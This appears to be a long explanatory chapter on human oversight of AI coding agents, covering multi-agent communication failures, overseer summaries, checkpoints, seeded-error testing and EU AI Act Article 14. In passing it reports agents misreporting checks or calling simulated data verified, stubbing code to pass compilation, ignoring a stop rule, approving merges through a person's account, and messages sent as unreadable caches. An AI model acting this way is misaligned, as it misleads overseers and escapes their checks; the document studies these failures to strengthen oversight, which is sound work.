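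Long and colleagues recommend that developers be able to get quickly from each status line to the code and decisions behind it, and that the level of detail vary with the task. Fixing a line of syntax needs less of the developer's involvement than changing how the service stores its data. The refund change should be her main task, because it depends on knowledge that only she and the support staff have. She should read its plan and test its exceptions herself, and use the dashboard to follow the login problem.

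## When agents send messages to each other

Many harnesses let one agent, called the orchestrator, start and instruct others, called subagents. If the developer hands the whole refund project to an orchestrator in one brief, it might give the refund rules to one subagent, the emails and help pages to a second, and the tests to a third. The orchestrator would then write each subagent a brief, which the developer might never read.

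### How these messages differ from a person's

| | Developer to agent | Agent to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most about 120 words a minute, typed | About 1,800 words a minute, at 40 tokens a second |
| Volume | Usually a few sentences or paragraphs | Limited mainly by cost and the context window |
| Exact copying | She can paste a file, but retells the rest from memory | The harness can copy any text exactly, though agents often send a summary |
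| Parallel reading | She reads one message at a time | Many agents can read the same message at once |
| Shared memory | Whatever she has written down for the agent | A common folder or log that every agent can read and often change |
| Readability to outsiders | Short enough for a colleague to read | Readable if it is text, but long and spread over many sessions |

An orchestrator can brief many subagents in seconds, and a mistake in its plan then affects all of them. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the orchestrator divided 22 of the program's commands among 20 subagents, which all started within 11 seconds. The orchestrator then waited for the whole batch, assuming that each subagent had two hours. Only two subagents had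 reported back when time ran out. Several commands were missing, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Shared memory also causes trouble if several agents can change it. In another of Li and colleagues' runs, two subagents both used the same temporary folder, /tmp/t1, for their test files. After one had filled the folder, the other deleted and recreated it, and the first carried on with the wrong files.

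### What copying text cannot supply

An orchestrator that summarises the developer's brief for each subagent may leave something out. If each retelling keeps a given constraint 90% of the time, the constraint survives three retellings about 73% of the time (0.9³). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) compares this to a "game of telephone". It recommends that subagents save their work as files and send the orchestrator a short reference, so anyone who needs the content can open the original.

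The harness can also attach the developer's brief word for word, so the email agent can read the exception for cancelled items even if the orchestrator leaves it out of its instructions.

Exact copies help only with facts that somebody has written down. If the developer had typed only her original two sentences, all three subagents could have received exact copies and discussed them at length without learning about the delivery charge.

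Sometimes an agent has a fact that another agent needs and doesn't pass it on. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervising agent that told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had read documentation saying that the username was a phone number. It tried the email address anyway, then reported that the login details were wrong and asked for the correct ones. It never mentioned what the documentation said, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing.

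Even a fact that reaches the right agent may have no effect, because the agent has to pick it out of a long record. In 41 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the error was in some agent's input before the failure, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, for example, was supposed to verify the distances to several gyms. It noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

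Sending more text can make this worse. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, Claude Code combined its subagents' findings into an 80,000-character brief. The agent that received the brief investigated the same questions again and had not written the required file when the run ended.

### The dispute over using several agents

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition published seemingly opposite advice on multi-agent systems within a day of each other. Anthropic described the research feature of its assistant Claude, in which a lead agent plans a search and starts subagents that look for information in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window and returns only the information it selects as most important. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published Yan's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025).

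Anthropic reported that a group of agents, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. When asked for all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the group divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

The group also used far more tokens. Anthropic's groups typically use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents, or about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. On a public test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain may therefore come more from the extra tokens than from the division of work. Anthropic presents groups mainly as a way to use more tokens on a problem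 than one context window allows.

Yan objects that subagents can produce inconsistent work. In his example, an orchestrator splits a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the original request may not be enough, because the orchestrator has usually learned more from the conversation and its own searches. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full trace.

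He then argues that even this fails when the two work at the same time, because each makes choices that nobody specified, such as the drawing style, and cannot see the other's choices. He recommends defaulting to a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a second model to compress the history if the task is very long.

Sharing full traces is expensive as well. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, compare two ways to run a chain of n steps in which each step needs only the result of the one before. If each result is b tokens long and every step receives only the previous result, the model reads about n × b tokens in total. If every step receives the whole history, it reads about

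b × (1 + 2 + … + n) = b × n(n + 1)/2.

With 50 steps and 1,000 tokens per result, the first method uses 50,000 tokens and the second uses 1,275,000. The first method works only if somebody knows in advance what each step needs. In the refund project, an orchestrator might reasonably decide that the email agent doesn't need the paragraph about cancelled items.

The two companies disagreed less than the title of Yan's post suggests. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly be done in parallel than research does, and that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context. Its later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, advises starting with one agent. It describes teams whose separate agents for planning, execution and review lost context at every handoff and used more tokens for coordination than for the work itself.

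Yan's position had changed by April 2026. *Multi-Agents* (2026) reports that groups of agents now work at Cognition if only one agent writes and the others contribute information or criticism. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Yan found that the reviewer works best when it has seen none of the coding agent's context, an exception to his earlier advice to share everything. He suggests that a reviewer without the original instructions is freer to question them, and that models reason better over shorter texts.

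For larger projects, Cognition lets a managing agent divide work among others. According to Yan, this at first caused several problems. Managing agents gave overly detailed instructions despite having little information about the code, and agents acted as if the agents they had started had the same information, when they did not. Subagents did not report discoveries that other subagents needed unless the developers had specifically built that in. Yan considers all the remaining problems to be communication problems.

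### What the comparisons found

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a more controlled test than either company. They gave single agents and groups the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps. They compared four kinds of group: agents that work separately and have their results combined, agents that report to an orchestrator, agents that debate, and a mixture of the last two. The table compares the best and worst kinds of group with a single agent.

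| Task | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing reported faults in code | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, several agents could look into regulation, news and company filings at the same time, and average performance rose from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. In the groups, one agent researched the recipe, one checked the stock and one crafted. Only the crafting agent did necessary work, and the messages among the agents used up steps.

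Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and agents under an orchestrator 4.4 times. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often groups failed. Measured by failed tasks, groups had 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's error rate. Both measures favour an orchestrator that checks results before combining them.

They also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance on sets of tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models they tested date from 2025, and two of the six tests used only 20 tasks per configuration.

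Li and colleagues used newer models and three commercial coding agents that decide for themselves when to start subagents. They ran 354 tasks with subagents turned on and off, for a total of 2,124 runs. The table compares results on the shortest tasks, which are single fixes from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with results on the longest, which come from LoopsBench, a benchmark of sustained development.

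| Agent | Short tasks solved, without → with subagents | Long tasks solved, without → with subagents | Tokens on long tasks, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71% → 71% | 21% → 25% | 4.5 times as many |
| Claude Code | 83% → 59% | 7% → 21% | 1.4 times as many |
| Kimi Code | 77% → 59% | 25% → 25% | 3.7 times as many |

The results roughly fit the 45% threshold. Single agents already solved most of the short tasks, and adding subagents either didn't help or made results worse. On the long tasks, where single agents solved a quarter or less, two of the three improved. But there are exceptions in the middle of the range, where Claude Code improved from 58% to 65% on one benchmark and fell from 43% to 27% on another. The gains on the longest tasks also come from few tasks and few runs. Claude Code's gain of 14 percentage points comes from four tasks out of 28, and Li and colleagues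 rarely repeated a run.

Running subagents in parallel rarely saved time. Average running time rose with subagents in 14 of 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Of the 366 cases that an agent solved both alone and with subagents, it was faster with subagents in 28%. An overseer also gets a much longer trace. On LoopsBench, Claude Code ran 107 commands per task alone and 792 with subagents.

### Why groups of agents fail

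Two catalogues of failures help test Yan's explanation that split context leads to conflicting decisions. Cemri and colleagues labelled 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems and attributed 44.2% of the failures to system design, 32.3% to poor alignment between agents, and 23.5% to missing or faulty checks of the result.

The middle category sounds like Yan's explanation, but in 13.2 of its 32.3 percentage points, an agent's action did not match its own reasoning, which can also happen with a single agent. Problems such as drifting off the task, not asking for clarification or ignoring another agent make up the rest of the category, about a fifth of all failures. The systems mostly ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and a language model assigned most of the labels. The study did not include single agents for comparison, so some of the other failures, such as repeating a step, may be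 just as common when an agent works alone.

Li and colleagues found 804 problems in the 1,062 runs that allowed subagents. Only 9.3% involved missing or badly transmitted context. The largest group, at 26.5%, was agents writing to the same or related files at the same time. In one run, a subagent replaced the orchestrator's finished program with a different version, and the orchestrator had to reconcile the two. Such problems support Yan's later advice to let only one agent write. The count includes problems in runs that eventually passed every test, so the percentages don't show what caused the failures.

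The low figure for context is probably an undercount, because people who read a trace can't tell when all the agents lacked a fact that appears nowhere in it. They can see one agent overwrite another's file, but an overpaid refund caused by a missing fact would probably not be among the 804.

For the refund project, the evidence favours having one agent write the code and then the emails. Subagents could do the reading beforehand. One might list every page that mentions the 14-day period, and another might look for past refunds that differ from the calculated amount. Finding the $10 differences would help only if the second subagent reported them to the agent that writes the refund rules, and according to Yan, subagents don't do this by default.

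### Sending internal states instead of text

Agents can also communicate without words. When a model reads a text, it calculates long lists of numbers for every token and stores many of them in a cache, which it uses to write each new token. When the model writes an ordinary message, it reduces its calculations to one token at a time, and the receiving model has to build its own cache from those tokens.

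Much of the sender's calculation never reaches the receiver. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. A single list of 4,096 numbers inside the model, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. Most of those bits may be useless to the receiver, but they can record distinctions that a word loses, such as how close the model came to choosing a different word.

Cache-to-Cache, a method from 2025, sends the cache instead of text. Different models store their caches in different forms, so the developers train a small network to translate the sender's cache and merge it into the receiver's. The network also learns which of the receiver's layers benefit from the merging. The developers report about 3% to 5% higher accuracy than with text messages, at roughly twice the speed.

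LatentMAS, also from 2025, needs no extra training but relies on agents that use the same kind of model. For a number of steps, an agent feeds its last internal state back in as the next input without turning it into a word. It then hands its cache to the next agent, and only the last agent in the chain writes text. Its developers report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than with single models or text messages, 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and about four times the speed.

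Both teams tested small open models on benchmark questions, so the gains may not carry over to long projects. Both methods also need access to the models' internals, which companies that sell models as online services usually don't provide. The coding agents in Li and colleagues' study exchanged text and files.

An overseer could not read messages that agents sent as caches. If the agent that compared past refunds passed on its finding this way, the developer would see that it had sent something, but not what. She could not search the message for "delivery", quote it in a handoff note or show it to the support staff. The agent could also write her a summary, but she could not check it against what the agent had sent.

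### When readable text is misleading

Readable messages can also be inaccurate. The 13.2% reported by Cemri and colleagues are cases in which an agent's written reasoning pointed to one action but the agent took another. In 25 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, the original error was made-up information. For example, an agent reported a search or check it had never carried out, and other agents relied on the report.

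An agent's written reasoning can also leave out what led to its action. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can tell from its reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra. People who oversee agents by reading what the agents write to themselves or each other therefore cannot assume that newer models will be easier to monitor.

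A message is more trustworthy when something outside the agent confirms it. If a subagent writes that all tests pass, the harness can attach its own record of the test run. If the subagent writes that it changed only the emails, the harness can list the files that were changed. There is no such record for a statement like "I chose this approach because it is simpler", so the overseer should treat it as an unverified claim.

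### What the overseer should receive

Agents can exchange too many messages for a person to read them all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files around a security evaluation that led to a break-in at the company Hugging Face. If each contained 50 words, one person reading 238 words a minute would need about 245 hours, or six working weeks, to read all 3.5 million words. Many of the files were probably longer than 50 words.

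An overseer needs a short selection instead. It should include decisions that other agents build on, disagreements between agents, and any change in what the group is working on. Each item should link to the original messages. For the refund project, with separate agents for the rules, the emails and the past refunds, it might read:

> **Decision:** The rules agent pays all refunds under $200 without approval. [message, 11:05]<br>
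> **Disagreement:** The agent checking past refunds found nine where staff paid $10 less than the service had calculated, all on orders with a cancelled item. The rules agent replied that the calculation was outside its task. [messages, 11:12 and 11:14]<br>
> **Change of scope:** The email agent also rewrote the page about exchanges, which the brief does not mention. [message, 11:20]

The developer can read this in about 20 seconds. The disagreement is the most useful item, because she can explain it immediately and neither agent can. A progress summary would probably have left it out, since the rules agent had already settled the matter.

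Software can find some of these items without judging what is important. It can compare the files an agent changed with those named in the developer's brief, and check whether every subagent's instructions include each constraint in that brief. Finding disagreements usually takes a model, which may miss or understate some of them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a catalogue of such failures, warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look more trustworthy.

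The overseer can test the selection by reading a random sample of the messages it left out. If she reads 300 and finds none that she should have seen, she can be about 95% confident that such messages make up less than 1% of those left out, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. At 50 words each, the sample takes about an hour to read. But 1% of 70,000 messages is 700, so she should draw extra samples from the kinds of messages that would do the most damage if missed, such as instructions to any agent that can pay out money.

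## Designing a whole workflow and testing its oversight

An overseer has to brief the agent, answer its questions, review its work and supervise other agents in one working day, and saving time on one of these tasks often adds time to another. A hurried brief, for example, leads to more questions and a longer review. The developer at the shop therefore plans oversight of the refund change as a whole, starting with a list of what the agent might do.

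### Sorting actions by reversibility and harm

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Harm if it goes wrong | Who lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code and a list of past refunds without names | Nothing to undo | Very little | The agent |
| Edit and test a copy of the billing service | Yes, by deleting the copy | Some wasted work | The agent |
| Publish new help pages | Yes, but some customers will have read them | Customers expect the wrong refund | The developer, all pages at once |
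| Switch on the new rules | Only for future refunds | About $10 on each affected order | The developer and the head of support |
| Email every customer | No | A promise the shop may have to keep | The developer and the head of support |
| Repeat a refund payment that seems to have failed | No | A customer gets the money twice | The billing service, after checking for an earlier payment |

The shop can make the switch to the new rules safer with a shadow run. Staff keep approving every refund, while the new version of the service only records what it would have done. A script then lists the refunds that the service would have paid automatically but in a different amount from the one staff approved. If 2% of refunds involve a cancelled item, a shadow run of 150 refunds has a 95% chance of including at least one such refund (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The delivery charge could then show up as a $10 difference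 even if everyone had forgotten the rule.

Preventing duplicate payments requires a technical safeguard. Payment software often attaches a key to each request so that it can recognise and ignore duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent rewrites its request on every attempt, so a key derived from the request may differ between attempts. The billing service should derive the key from the customer's return number, which stays the same however the agent words the request.

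### Checkpoints and reviewers

The agent stops three times. After reading the code, it shows the developer its assumptions and plan. When its tests pass, the developer runs her own, and the head of support looks at a page of example orders. After the shadow run, the developer and the head of support go through the differences and decide whether to switch on the rules. Between these stops, the agent asks a question only when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption.

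An agent may keep working even when its instructions tell it to stop. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the orchestrator had to compare the project's files after each block of tasks and stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 comparisons but stopped work in only four of those 11 cases. Most of the changes came from the authors' requests during the work or from the computing environment, so the agents had rarely exceeded their tasks, but the orchestrator was deciding for itself when the rule applied.

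Abdo and Brom also cite a study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. In 71 of the next 263 merges, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. The refund agent should therefore have neither the password for releasing code nor access to a reviewer's account.

The head of support takes part because she knows what her staff correct by hand. She can't read the diff, but she can check a page that lists a dozen orders and the amount the service would pay on each. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an overseer not benefit from the work being approved. Neither the developer nor the head of support fully meets this condition. The developer wants to finish the task, and automatic refunds would save the head of support's staff time, although she would also have to deal with the complaints. She needs half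 an hour for the review and the authority to stop the release.

The developer also limits how many tasks are open at once. In a steady process, the average number of open tasks equals the completion rate multiplied by the average time per task (Little's law). If 12 tasks finish in an eight-hour day, or 1.5 an hour, and each takes two hours from brief to acceptance, she has 1.5 × 2 = 3 tasks open on average. If she kept six open and still finished 12 a day, each would take four hours and she would have twice as many to remember. She therefore starts a new task only when one of the three is done, even if her fan-out would allow more agents.

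### A budget for attention

Suppose each of the 12 tasks takes the developer 10 minutes to brief, 3 minutes for questions and 12 minutes to review. The total is

12 × (10 + 3 + 12) = 300 minutes, or 5 hours.

This is 63% of an eight-hour day, below the 70% at which operators in older studies began to do significantly worse. But if she also needs 2 minutes to recall the context when a question arrives and another 2 before the review, the total rises by 48 minutes to 73% of the day.

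If the load doubles to 24 tasks, the same routine takes 10 hours. She could get back to five hours by halving the time for every task, but a change that pays out money would then get the same 6-minute review as a correction to a help page. She should first postpone tasks that nobody needs yet, put facts that she keeps repeating into an instruction file, and leave formatting to software. If 24 tasks still remain, she can spend more of the five hours on those where a mistake would do more harm.

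| Kind of task | Number | Brief | Questions | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects money or customer data | 4 | 10 min | 3 min | 12 min | 100 min |
| Other changes to the code | 8 | 7 min | 2 min | 6 min | 120 min |
| Wording and other changes that are easy to undo | 12 | 3 min | None | 2 min | 60 min |
| Extra review of two tasks from the row above, picked at random | | | | 10 min each | 20 min |

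The random reviews show whether the 2-minute reviews are good enough. If one in ten of the easy tasks has a defect, ten extra reviews over a working week have a 65% chance of including at least one defective task (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The plan fails if too many tasks affect money. Ten of these instead of four would add an hour, and the developer should then ask for a second reviewer or refuse some of the work.

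### Two projects that replaced most of the reading

Two engineers have each described a project in which agents wrote about a million lines of code, far more than the people involved intended to read. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built for internal use without writing any code by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust while keeping its behaviour the same. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

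| | OpenAI's product | Port of Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An empty project | 535,496 lines of working code |
| People | Three engineers, later seven | One supervising engineer |
| Time | Five months | 11 days |
| Checks that replaced most reading | Agent reviewers, custom rules in software, agents operating the running product | Existing tests, at least two agent reviewers per change, the compiler |
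| What people still did | Set priorities, wrote acceptance criteria, judged results | Wrote a guide with the agent, watched the runs, read part of the code |
| Reported problems | One day a week of clean-up, later automated | 19 known regressions, all fixed |

One person reading 30 lines a minute would need about 14 working weeks to read the million lines of the Bun port once. Together, the agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. He first spent three hours discussing how to translate each pattern from Zig to Rust, had the agent record the result in a guide, and tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.

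One agent then translated each file, and two others looked for errors. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. He spent much of his time reading the agents' output for signs that the process was failing. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify them. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. This stopped the problem within a few hours, without anyone correcting each case by hand.

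The most important check was Bun's test suite, which compares actual with expected results more than a million times. People had written the tests for the old version, in a language that did not depend on Zig. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on six platforms, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

These conditions made the port easier to oversee without reading all the code. The old program already defined what Bun should do in almost every situation, so the agents had few such decisions to make. The Rust compiler could also reject many of the memory errors that had occurred in the old version. The refund change has neither advantage, because it is meant to change what the service does, and the shop's tests describe the old rules.

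Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, faults the old version did not have. Most came from lines that looked alike in the two languages but behaved differently. In one case, a developer had placed a necessary step inside a check. Zig runs this kind of check in every build, but Rust leaves it out of released builds, so the step disappeared there too. The fault affected only some projects.

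Anthropic's Claude Code has used the port since June 2026, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting his own copy. The port therefore works well enough for a widely used product, but nobody knows how many regressions have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI's team had no old program to compare its product with. It made the product easier for agents to test by letting them start a separate copy for each change, operate it in a browser and search its logs. Software also enforced rules about which parts of the code could depend on each other, and its error messages included instructions for fixing violations. People could review changes but did not have to. Few checks blocked a merge, because the team thought waiting would slow it down more than correcting mistakes later. Lopopolo says having so few checks would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

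The team later spent some of the time it had saved by skipping review on cleaning up the code. Until it automated much of this work, it spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, removing poor code that agents had copied from one place to another. By a rough estimate, reading a million lines over five months would also have taken three engineers about one day a week each. Reading the code might not have prevented the problem, and reading lines that agents later replaced would have taken extra time. But the comparison suggests that the team could have read its code if it had thought this worthwhile. Lopopolo doesn't report the number of defects, and he cautions against assuming that the approach works elsewhere without a similar investment.

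*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website about the OpenAI post, argues that a good harness should direct people's effort to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it. At the shop, their effort matters most where the code depends on unwritten rules that more agent reviewers could not have supplied, such as the one about delivery charges.

### Measuring whether oversight works

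A team can test its reviewers by planting known mistakes in some changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these mistakes canaries, and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or more training for the reviewer. The shop should plant mistakes only in the test copy and keep a list of them, so that someone can remove every one before release.

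Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors. The rate is 60%, but 20 is a small sample. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of errors and z = 1.96, the usual 95% interval for a proportion from a small sample (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which gives about 39% to 78%. The true rate could therefore be below half or above three quarters. To know it to within about 10 percentage points, the shop would need more than 90 seeded errors.

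The result also depends on which errors the shop plants. Reviewers who catch every misspelt label may still miss a refund that ignores a delivery charge. The head of support can supply realistic errors from past complaints. The shop should also count how many correct changes the reviewers reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Three more measures show what happens after a mistake enters the work.

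| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the moment the error enters the work until someone reports it | Errors that nobody has found yet are missing |
| Success of interventions | Share of interventions after which the error is gone and nothing else has broken | A stopped run may look like a corrected one |
| Human time | All minutes spent on briefing, questions, review and repair, per accepted task | Clean-up weeks later is easy to leave out |

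In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median time between the original error and its visible result was 67% of the run. In a three-hour run, this would be two hours in which other work could build on the mistake. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of these runs, but no response removed the error. The sample left out any runs that an intervention had saved, so it can't show how often interventions work. But it shows why a team should count successful corrections separately from alerts.

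The number of interventions alone is weak evidence of how well people oversee agents. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agents may have needed less help, or the staff may have paid less attention. Anthropic also reports that the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which makes it more likely that the agents needed less help, although Claude judged whether each task had succeeded.

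Tests of oversight should measure accuracy as well as time, because people can also save time by reading carelessly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. With an AI assistant, their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher in 204 paired comparisons, and they needed 24% to 34% less time. Their confidence did not rise significantly.

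### Equal accuracy with unequal amounts of review

An agent's accuracy does not show how much human review it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One task was to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. An oversight policy then accepted some verdicts and sent the rest, for instance all those below a certain confidence, to a clinician.

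The method, called READY, looks for the cheapest policy that reaches a required reliability R:

minimise cost(policy), subject to reliability(policy) ≥ R.

The researchers choose the policy using one set of cases and then test it, unchanged, on another. Without this second step, a policy might look good only because it happened to fit the cases used to choose it.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%. Over 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews, which at 12 minutes each would take more than 19 hours of a clinician's time.

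Two equally accurate agents can require different amounts of review, depending on how well their confidence identifies their errors. Suppose each agent gets 725 of 1,000 cases right and the target is 760, so a reviewer has to correct 35 errors. If she corrects half of the errors she sees, she must see 70. If half of the first agent's low-confidence cases are wrong, she has to read 140 cases to find 70 errors. If the second agent's confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors, only 27.5% of the cases it sends her are wrong, and she has to read about 255.

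Chatrath and colleagues assumed how well the reviewer would do instead of observing real clinicians. In the invented example, a reviewer who corrected only a third of the errors would need to read 210 or about 382 cases. People in experiments often miss a third or more of the errors in plausible work, so the percentages may not carry over to a real hospital. A target of 76% also leaves almost a quarter of the audits wrong, so the result is more a demonstration of the method than a recommended standard.

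Review based on confidence would not have helped with the original refund change, because nothing indicated to the agent that the calculation might be wrong. The shop should send every order with a cancelled item to its staff, however confident the software is. The shop can still use READY's approach to compare agents by the total human time each one needs to reach the same share of correct refunds.

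### The dispute over friction

Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately adding some friction, the designers' term for steps that slow a user down. Software companies usually try to remove such steps. They argue that supervising agents leads to the out-of-the-loop problem and a loss of skill. They add that this decline could affect later models, because a company that trains its agents on people's approvals may reward whatever tired reviewers accept.

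Their proposals make a person think before she approves. She might write down her own answer before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" At the shop, the head of support would write down how much the shop should pay on the $130 order before looking at the service's amount. They also recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills.

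Anthropic argues that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks it is too early to prescribe particular forms of interaction, and wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode in Claude Code, which lets a user edit and approve the whole plan at once because people sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval.

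The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of approval fatigue, and they recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it. Neither side would have the refund developer approve every file search. They disagree about whether a person who mostly watches an agent will still be able to step in. Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring, while Mitchell and colleagues expect attention and skill to fade.

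The evidence does not settle this. Anthropic counted interruptions but not the errors that users missed, and it has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test their proposals on people overseeing agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also warn that measuring reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to score well on the measure.

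They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That makes the task harder, but people may still learn it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved far more silent defects after seeing their earlier results. Showing reviewers which seeded errors they missed may therefore help at least as much as making them answer questions.

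For the refund change, a small amount of friction is easy to justify. The figures are the same as for the longer review: a 5% chance of a silent defect and a loss of 1,200 minutes if it goes uncaught. Spending two minutes writing down the expected amount then saves more time than it takes, on average, if it raises the chance of catching the defect by more than 3.3 percentage points. The shop could test this by asking for a written answer on a random half of its changes. But it would need about 80 seeded errors in each half to reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, so the test would require a larger study.

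### What an overseer needs to be able to do

Passi and Singh also call for friction at selected points, based on their fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. They found that an overseer needs to know what the system can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, control how it behaves and, finally, be able to step in. Being able to pause a system is of little use if the overseer can't tell when to do it.

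In the refund workflow, the developer knows that the agent can't see the payment provider's website. She can observe differences in amounts through the shadow run, and she has control because the agent doesn't have the release password. She can step in by returning all refunds to staff approval, though this won't recover money the shop has already paid.

The computational biologists in the fieldwork ran the same tasks under fixed conditions and then examined the results and logs, rather than watching their agents continuously. The shop would use seeded errors in much the same way. Passi and Singh warn that complacency can make more reliable agents harder to oversee. They therefore want the companies that build agents to make finished work easier to trace back to the steps behind it. Organisations that use agents should give overseers enough time, training and authority, and arrange independent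 reviews after failures. At the shop, the head of support's half hour therefore has to be part of her working day.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 makes some of these conditions a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing them must be able, among other things, to understand a system's limits and to override or stop it. The oversight measures must match the risk, the context and how independently the system acts.

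The article does not require a person to approve every action, so it is not the kind of rule Anthropic objects to. It comes closest to requiring this for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The shop's refund service would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not oblige the shop to involve the head of support.
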